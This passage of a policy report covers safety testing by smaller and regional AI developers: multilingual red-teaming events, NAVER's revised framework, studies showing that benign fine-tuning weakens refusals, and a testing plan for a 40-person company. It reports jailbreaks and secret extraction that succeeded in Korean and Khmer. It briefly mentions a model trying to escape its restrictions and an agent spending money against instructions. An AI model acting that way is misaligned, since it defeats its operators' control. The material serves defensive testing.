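Few companies can do all this alone, so it makes sense to pool the work. Vij and colleagues' study was a joint test by government AI institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10% to 15% of the English ones.

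Resistance to jailbreaks was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. The Korean team examined 127 hidden-instruction attacks that had different outcomes in Korean and English, and 98 of them worked only in Korean. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 points.

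These results come from one run of each test and a small number of reviewers, and both models are now old. The prompts will probably stay useful for longer than the results, and the institutes made them available through Moonshot, a free testing tool. The network has since run a third joint exercise on AI agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

Singapore has organised tests with people instead of fixed prompts. In November 2024, IMDA brought together 54 specialists to look for bias in four models while behaving like ordinary users. Reviewers accepted 1,335 examples, 86.1% of which took only one message. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted examples. That share depends on how many prompts people wrote in each language and how well they wrote them, so it is not a failure rate.

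The second event tested simulated apps for leaks of confidential data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to extract a secret in English, while the same app revealed it in response to the first simple question in Khmer. One person's experience with one app proves little about Khmer in general, but it shows how badly an English test can overstate an app's security.

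Singapore also runs a testing programme for companies, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that the technology arm of Kasikornbank, a Thai bank, entered a chatbot meant only to explain staff benefits. Testers wrote to it in Thai, Thai in Latin letters, English, and a mixture of Thai and English. In reply to one Thai prompt, the chatbot named specific shares in a way that users could take as investment advice. A general test of the underlying model would probably have missed this, because talking about shares is a fault only in a product that isn't meant to discuss them.

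Researchers have published test sets for many other languages. *IndicSafe* covers 12 in South Asia, and *XL-SafetyBench* includes Arabic, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Korean. Sabadin and colleagues describe AfriHate, in which native speakers labelled hate speech and abuse in 15 African languages. Smaller languages sometimes have their own test set, such as *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026). A developer should check what each set measures, because a collection of hate speech is useful for testing a filter but won't show whether a chatbot helps with fraud.

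### NAVER turns from models to services

NAVER has more experience with local testing than most regional developers. Its researchers built Korean datasets on bias and sensitive questions, and the company uses them on its HyperCLOVA X models and publishes parts of them. It was also South Korea's partner in both of Singapore's events. When it published its first framework, NAVER planned to work with governments and companies abroad on risks and benchmarks specific to other cultures.

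NAVER's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) mostly concerned models. The company replaced it on 7 July 2026 with its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), which mostly concerns services.

| | 2024 framework | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Loss of human control over AI, and misuse such as making biochemical weapons | Danger to life and safety, economic harm and unjust discrimination |
| What NAVER reviews | Its most capable models, and the purpose of each AI system | Each service, including those that combine several companies' models |
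| When | Every three months for the most capable models, or after a sixfold rise in performance | From planning to after launch, with no fixed interval |
| Response to the highest risk | Do not deploy | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating afterwards |
| Final decision | The board's risk management committee | The same committee |

Under version 2.0, a service team first checks whether the service could cause any of the three kinds of harm to users, other members of society or the wider "AI service ecosystem", and how. The team then checks whether the service belongs to a field that South Korean law treats as high-impact, such as lending. If it does and the possible harm is serious, NAVER assesses the impact before launch and continues to test the service afterwards. A broad general service needs suitable safeguards before launch. For a narrow service with little potential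 for harm, the company relies more on fixing problems after launch.

NAVER set up its AI Safety Center in March 2026. A consultation process called CHEC 2.0 connects the center with the company's service teams. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, reports that NAVER applied the process to its AI Tab from design to launch.

NAVER's new process is an improvement for most of its users. The same model may be harmless in a shopping guide but dangerous in a service that gives medical advice, and the old review of models could not easily distinguish the two. The new process also applies when NAVER uses another company's model. The pre-launch assessment matters more because South Korea has no official route for testing a model before release.

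NAVER gave up its clearest promises in version 2.0 of its framework. The old framework set a goal of completing a review every three months. This was a fairly soft commitment, but outsiders could ask each quarter whether NAVER had met it. Version 2.0 gives no date for reviews.

The loss of the sixfold trigger matters less. NAVER planned to use computing power as an indicator of performance, and a company that quadrupled its training compute every year would take more than 15 months to reach a sixfold increase. The three-month review would nearly always have come first, so the trigger would have mattered mainly when a much larger model arrived between two reviews.

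Dropping the loss-of-control category is harder to defend. NAVER does not explain the change in version 2.0, although it is introducing agents that act on users' behalf and expects AI services to become more autonomous. An agent that spends a customer's money against instructions could still count as causing economic harm, but that category fits much less clearly when a model tries to escape its restrictions during development, before it is part of any service. NAVER also removed its "do not deploy" rule. It still says it will decide whether a service meets its safety standards, but not what those standards are or what happens to a service that fails. It could restore much of what it removed by adding a dated test of each major model and a rule that a failed test stops the launch.

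### Abu Dhabi and Singapore

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, a publicly backed regional developer that makes the Falcon models, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but had not published a safety framework by December 2025. It does release model weights, so outsiders can test the models without asking permission. Choi and colleagues, for example, ran Falcon-H1-34B on their own computers.

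AI Singapore, a national research programme, never signed the Seoul commitments, but it entered its SEA-LION model in IMDA's 2024 exercise, where people from several countries tested it without knowing whose model it was. The version they tested was built on Google's Gemma 2, so part of its behaviour came from another developer's model. IMDA's main results combine all four models and do not show how SEA-LION performed individually.

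Customers in either region would learn more from a test by native speakers than from a signature on a general commitment. A framework would add a public statement of what the developer will do when a test goes badly, which the red teaming did not provide. Neither developer had offered both such a test and a framework by the end of 2025.

### What local developers do better, and what they cannot do

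A regional developer can more easily find people who recognise a *jeonse* fraud, know which local insult is serious, or notice that an emergency number is out of date. It can also test the mixture of languages and scripts that its customers really use. These advantages help only if the developer uses them. In France, Mistral Large 3 noticed just 11% of the French cultural problems in Choi and colleagues' test, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.6. (Mistral, a French company, also received a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute.)

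Training a model on local text does not ensure that it can detect local cultural problems either. Most of the 27 local models in the same study detected fewer than 15% of their own country's cultural problems, and several detected none. Many of these models were small, but some large ones also did badly.

Several of the local models also looked safer than they were. CroissantLLM, a small French-English model, gave unsafe answers to only 8.0% of attacks, but it scored close to guessing on a test of general knowledge. Choi and colleagues found that several models with low failure rates often gave irrelevant or incoherent replies, which they call "comprehension-masked safety". If the developer improves such a model's comprehension of the language, it may start to answer harmful requests. Testers should count real refusals separately from nonsense, and repeat the safety tests whenever the model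 gets better at the language.

Local knowledge also helps little in judging whether a model could assist with a biological weapon or break into a computer network, because the dangerous knowledge is much the same in every country. These tests also need specialists and equipment that few regional developers have. A company that builds on someone else's model can report the failures it finds in its own language to the original developer, along with the prompts and an explanation of the local context. It can block such requests in its own product in the meantime, but only the original developer can correct the model for everyone else who uses it.

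## Which practices suit which kind of smaller developer

How much a smaller developer has to test depends largely on what it changes. A company that uses a model on another firm's servers keeps most of the original safeguards. A company that fine-tunes an open model can remove some of them without noticing, and one that trains its own model has to build nearly all of its safeguards itself.

### What comes with the model

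The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, describes some protections that change the model itself, such as removing dangerous material from the training data and teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. Others operate outside the model, including filters, monitoring, account checks and staged access. Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets only the protections built into the model.

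| | Builds on another firm's servers | Fine-tunes an open model | Trains its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes with the model | Trained refusals, plus the host's filters, account checks and monitoring | Trained refusals, and published test results for the original version | Nothing, unless the company reuses someone else's safety data or filters |
| Lost or missing | Any assurance about the company's own instructions, documents and tools | Everything that ran on the original developer's servers, and possibly some refusals | Everything the company does not build |
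| Tests to run again | The whole product, whenever the host changes the model or the company changes its instructions or tools | Refusals, needless refusals, privacy and the product's own risks, in every language, after each fine-tune | All of these after the last stage of training, plus a screen for dangerous abilities |

A host's filters deal mainly with misuse that worries the host. They would probably not have stopped Kasikornbank's staff-benefits chatbot from naming shares.

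Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argued in January 2024 that this brings a closed model's risks much closer to those of an open one. A company that fine-tunes this way should repeat the tests in the middle column, even if the host's filters are still running.

A developer that trains its own model needs to test the version it will release, because later training can change how safe the model is. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared twelve versions of the open OLMo 3 model and found higher rates of unsafe answers in versions other than Instruct, the one trained to follow instructions. Two small reasoning models in the same paper gave unsafe answers about 54% to 58% of the time, compared with about 6% to 22% for small Instruct models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families.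 These were different models, so reasoning training may not account for the whole gap. A company choosing an open model should check that the published safety results belong to the exact version it downloads.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

A company can make its model less safe by training it on ordinary text. For *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using harmless data, such as general instructions, programming tasks and maths problems. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests, but with 34% to 59% after light fine-tuning on general instructions or programming tasks.

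Training on maths problems and medical exam questions usually made little difference to compliance, although maths raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model. Repeating the same training with a different random starting point typically changed the results by 5 points, and sometimes by as much as 26. A company that retrains on the same data therefore still needs to test the new version.

The fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, it separated the two kinds almost perfectly in every version. Just before the model began its answer, however, the activity for harmful requests had moved closer to that for harmless ones, and it had moved furthest in the versions that complied most. The models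 kept the distinction but acted on it less, which may help explain why a few examples of refusals can repair much of the loss.

Customer-service data can have the same effect. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs of real booking-support messages reduced the average rate of clear refusals from 42.6% to single digits. The drop was largest when the messages still contained personal data, so removing names, addresses and booking details before training is worthwhile for safety as well as privacy.

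General safety tests can miss the harms that matter most to a particular business. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a credit-risk assistant fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, which would have given a lender little reason to worry. But it stopped refusing hostile prompts about fair lending altogether, and the share of its answers to them that used characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. A repair raised the general refusal rate to 97.5%, yet 83.3% of the lending answers still showed this bias. The lending percentages are consistent with a test of only 24 prompts, so they are rough, and the researchers work for Lexsi Labs, which publishes the repair software.

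Developers can also miss safety problems that depend on language. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested 357 small models across nine languages. After fine-tuning on harmless Portuguese text, one Gemma model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Fine-tuning the same model in English hardly changed its compliance in English. Some other models became less compliant, so a company can't predict the result from the language alone.

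The damage can reach languages that were not in the fine-tuning data. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. The share of its Korean answers to harmful requests that an automated grader flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, with no detected change in English. The Korean share rose about as much when the Korean examples were left out.

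Some of that rise came from the grader. Three native Korean readers outside the team judged the answers without knowing which version had written each one. They confirmed that the fine-tuned model was worse, but their estimates of the rise were only about 40% to 75% as large as the grader's. The grader had also begun to flag more answers to harmless questions. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned models can produce incoherent answers, which automated graders judge unreliably.

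Fine-tuning can make a model more or less safe. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* covers 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, which often improved on some safety tests and got worse on others. Among medical models in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), UltraMedical was consistently safer than the model it was fine-tuned from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that a medical version of a Qwen model made biased judgements in 13 of 40 pairs of cases, compared with 6 of 40 for the original. With so few cases, that difference could be chance, but the medical version also did worse on every other safety measure in the study.

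When a model stops refusing harmful requests, how much it matters depends on the product. A criminal can already download the original open model and train away its refusals, so a weakened customer-service bot gives him little extra help. Ordinary users are more at risk, such as a loan applicant whom the model judges by religion or a distressed customer who gets self-harm instructions instead of a crisis line. A small company should focus most of its testing on cases like these.

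### What smaller developers do now

Most well-intentioned developers probably do not know that fine-tuning has made their model less safe, according to Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. Many models could be affected, since *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports about 2,700 derivatives of just four small models on Hugging Face.

Surveys suggest most developers do some testing, though often casually. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 people who build software with existing AI models and surveyed another 86. Fourteen interviewees described testing for failures, but for some this meant trying a few random questions. Half relied on the model's supplier to have dealt with safety. One said of choosing a Meta model, "You don't really need to think too much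 about the ethical side."

Far fewer interviewees studied the risks before choosing a model. Five checked the model's record, and three considered what would be sensitive for their users. Collecting users' feedback about failures was the least common practice in the survey, and 12.8% of respondents never did it. More than 80% said they lacked staff for this work, and 74% said they lacked money or time. Only a minority of interviewees worked at small organisations, so the results may make small companies look better than they are.

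In another survey, reported in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), about 80% of product managers who work with generative AI had adopted at least one responsible practice, but only 25.4% had audited their tools and 14.2% had done red teaming. People tend to overstate their own good conduct, so the true shares could be lower.

A few smaller developers have published safety frameworks. METR lists an *AGI Readiness Policy* from the start-up Magic and a *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* from the Canadian company Cohere. A company can publish a framework without settling who decides what. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere 7% for risk governance, the lowest score of the twelve companies they assessed, but eight of the twelve scored zero on having an executive risk officer. A 40-person company could do better than those eight by appointing one person to that role.

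### Which practices to adopt

The table is for products that could upset or mislead people, or cost them money, but that nobody's life depends on. A medical product would need more than the table lists.

| Practice | Builds on another firm's servers | Fine-tunes an open model | Trains its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of the finished product | Needed: the host has not tested this product | Needed: refusals may have weakened | Needed: nobody else has tested the model |
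| Named person who can stop a release | Needed: someone must be free to say no | Needed: same reason | Needed: same reason |
| Contact for reporting problems | Needed: users see faults that tests miss | Needed: same reason | Needed: also for companies that build on the model |
| Incident log | Needed: shows which faults to report to the host | Needed: shows whether a fault returns after retraining | Needed: same reason |
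| Monitoring | Needed: the host cannot recognise faults specific to the product | Needed: no monitoring comes with the weights | Needed on its own servers; out of reach on other people's |
| Tested way to withdraw the model | Needed: the host may also withdraw it | Needed: a bad update can reach every customer | Needed on its own servers; out of reach for published weights |
| Filters on requests and answers | Useful: the host already has some | Needed: the host's filters stayed behind | Needed on its own servers |
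| System card | Useful: one page naming the model and the changes | Needed: the original card no longer describes the model | Needed: no other record exists |
| Short published framework | Useful: tells customers what would stop a launch | Useful: same reason | Needed: no other company has set limits for the model |
| Tests of weapons and hacking abilities | Out of reach: rely on the host's results | Out of reach: compare with the original model | Full tests out of reach; a cheap screen is needed |
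| Outside assessment before release | Useful for products that affect health, credit or jobs | Useful for the same products | Useful for a major release, though expensive |

The framework can fit on a page. It should list the harms the product must not cause, the test results that would stop a launch, the person who decides whether to launch, and the changes that require new tests. In a company with 40 staff, the decision-maker should not be someone whose bonus depends on the launch date.

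A fine-tuned model's card can also be short. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, recording what changed, and stating which parts of the original card still apply. Without that last item, customers may assume the original developer's results apply to the new model.

For each problem, the incident log needs the date, the model version, what happened, who was affected and what the company did. The log is much more useful if it also records whether a test now covers the fault, because without a test, the next retraining could bring the fault back unnoticed.

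### Substitutes, and when they fail

Comparing a model with a similar one that someone has already assessed is the cheapest substitute. It works fairly well for choosing an original model. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) examined 21 open-weight models and found that patterns of refusal and compliance stayed stable within a model family across sizes and generations. The comparison also works for assessing dangerous abilities if the original model was far below a threshold and the new training data is unrelated to weapons or hacking.

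The comparison with the original tests fails for refusals once the company fine-tunes the model. In Seth and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on programming data lowered one model's average refusal rate by 0.3 points and another's by 64.5. The comparison also fails for abilities if the company trains the model on specialised laboratory or hacking data, or gives it much better tools than it had in the original tests.

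Several companies that use the same original model could share the cost of testing it in their language, and a small developer could pay a specialist for a few days of testing before a major release. But the results no longer apply once the model changes, so a company that retrains every month would have to keep paying for new tests. Purchased testing also fails if the tester examines a demonstration version without the product's real documents and tools, or softens its findings to win the next contract.

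A company can also limit what the product is able to do. A bot that can look up an order but has no permission to issue refunds cannot issue a fraudulent one, whatever it writes. The software has to enforce the limit, because a model may not follow an instruction. Narrowing the product does little to prevent bad advice on the topics it still covers.

Starting with known customers limits the number of people a fault can hurt and makes it easier to apologise and correct mistakes. But these customers, like a large developer's trusted partners, are unlikely to attack the product, so it still needs red teaming before it is released to strangers. They may also resemble each other, so a product that works well for them may not work well for children or people who write in another dialect.

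### A four-week plan for a 40-person company

Suppose the Lisbon company that fine-tunes an open 8-billion-parameter model for customer service will offer the bot in Portuguese and Spanish. It has one engineer for the project and two native speakers of each language, who normally answer customers' questions.

Hawkins and colleagues have published a set of 440 harmful requests in both languages, reviewed by native speakers. In each language, the company adds 250 harmless requests that sound alarming and 100 prompts of its own. Its own prompts test for failures that could occur in its business, such as inventing refund rules, revealing another customer's address, or mishandling a message from someone in distress. It runs the full set on the original and fine-tuned models, producing 3,160 answers for about $24 in computing at the prices assumed earlier.

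| Week | Task | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name the person who can stop the release, and agree the stopping rules | 6 |
| 1 | Remove personal data from the training messages | 16 |
| 1 | Write 200 local prompts, and have a second speaker check them | 30 |
| 1 | Translate and check the harmless requests | 8 |
| 1 | Set up the tests and run them on the original model | 12 |
| 2 | Fine-tune the model and run the same tests | 12 |
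| 2 | Read 800 answers without knowing which version wrote them | 40 |
| 2 | Have a second person read 200 of the same answers | 10 |
| 2 | Analyse the results and decide | 8 |
| 3 | Repair the model, test it again and read 300 answers | 31 |
| 3 | Set up filters and monitoring, and practise withdrawing the model | 24 |
| 3 | Write the framework and card, and open the contact address and log | 10 |
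| 4 | Read 100 conversations a day during the trial | 25 |
| 4 | Keep an engineer on call, fix faults and decide whether to continue | 16 |

The total is 248 hours, just under 4% of the company's working time that month. At $40 an hour, that costs about $9,900, although an engineer would cost more. The 800 answers in week 2 are all 400 answers to the local prompts, everything the automated grader flags (say, about 180), and a random sample of the rest.

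The company agrees its stopping rules before it sees any results:

- If an answer reveals another person's data or could endanger someone's life, the release stops until the company has fixed the cause.
- If harmful answers rise by more than 5 percentage points over the original model in either language, after correction by the human readers, the company repairs the model and tests it again.
- The same applies if refusals of harmless requests rise by more than 5 points.
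- If readers reject more than 3 of the 100 answers to local prompts in either language, the release waits.

The numbers are examples, and a lender or clinic would want stricter ones. Published experiments give some idea of whether the rules would work. In *Lost in Refusal*, all three outside Korean readers measured a rise of 6 points or more, which would have triggered the second rule. The credit-risk assistant lost only 4 points on general requests and would have passed that rule. Only prompts about lending would have revealed its fault, so the local prompts are the last tests to cut from the plan.

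If the model fails, the company can add some of the original model's refusals to the training data. Nikkumbh and colleagues did this with five copies of 47 refusals. In two runs, this lowered the share of Korean answers that the grader flagged from 15.5% and 18.9% to 6.2%, close to the original model's 5.2%. But the repaired model refused about 15% of harmless English requests, up from 9.6%, and nobody had read its answers to confirm that they were safer. The company should keep its test prompts out of the repair data.

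If the repair doesn't work, the company can launch with the original model and give it the company's help pages as reference material. That bot may sound less like the company's staff, but it keeps the original model's refusals. This option is worth testing in week 1 regardless, since the company may not need to fine-tune at all.

In week 4, the company's own staff use the bot for two days, some of them posing as difficult customers. Three known business customers then try it for three days, with a person ready to take over any conversation. If none of the 500 conversations contains a serious failure, such failures probably occur in fewer than 0.6% of similar conversations. The company then gives the bot to 10% of customers for two weeks, and after that to everyone.

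Throughout the rollout, the developer moves all customers back to the previous system after one confirmed privacy leak or dangerous answer. After three similar complaints in a day, it pauses any expansion until someone has investigated. The engineer should have practised switching back in week 3, including once in the evening, and recorded how long it took. More than one person should have the password, so that the model can still be withdrawn when one of them is away.

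Each later fine-tune requires repeating the work of week 2, which takes about 70 hours. That is a good reason to retrain every few months instead of every week, and to put facts that change often, such as prices, in documents the model can look up.

A company that builds on another firm's servers can skip the fine-tuning and repair but should keep the local prompts, the trial and the practised switch. A company that trains its own model needs the whole plan and a screen for dangerous abilities, which would probably take more than four weeks.

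### Whether it is only paperwork

A sceptical founder could argue that none of this has been shown to prevent harm, and that 248 hours would be better spent improving the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this view some support, describing the evidence that risk management works in practice as limited, partly because so few companies report incidents.

The evidence is strongest for testing again after fine-tuning. Researchers have repeatedly found that models small enough for a modest company to use became less safe after fine-tuning, and in some cases the supplier's results or a test in English would have missed the change. Direct evidence also supports reading answers in the customer's language and testing for the product's own risks. Adding refusals to the training data has reduced the measured loss of safety, but it has also made models refuse harmless requests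 more often. All of this evidence comes from experiments on models, and nobody has shown that small companies that run these tests go on to harm fewer customers.

For most of the other practices, a small company has to reason from what happened at large ones. OpenAI could undo its sycophantic GPT-4o update because it had a previous version to return to, and there is no obvious reason why keeping one would help a small company less. The same episode supports giving someone the authority to stop a release, since OpenAI launched the update even though its expert testers had noticed something wrong. Monitoring and a contact address also make sense by analogy, because a company may learn about irresponsible or unintended use only once people have the product. Such use played a part in 30.9% of the 874 incidents that Gao and colleagues examined.

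The founder has a stronger case about published frameworks. Evidence that they change decisions is mixed even at large developers, and there is no direct evidence that they help small ones. A page of stopping rules can still be worth writing, because it is harder to explain away a bad result after agreeing in advance what counts as one. A 20-page policy copied from Anthropic would probably be a waste of time. After six months, the company can check whether its own documents matter. If faults have appeared in the log but no test, release date or product feature has changed because of them, the programme is producing paperwork without affecting decisions.

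A company with only 40 hours should spend 20 of them writing local prompts, 10 reading the new model's answers, 8 practising the switch back to the old system, and 2 setting up an address that someone checks every day.
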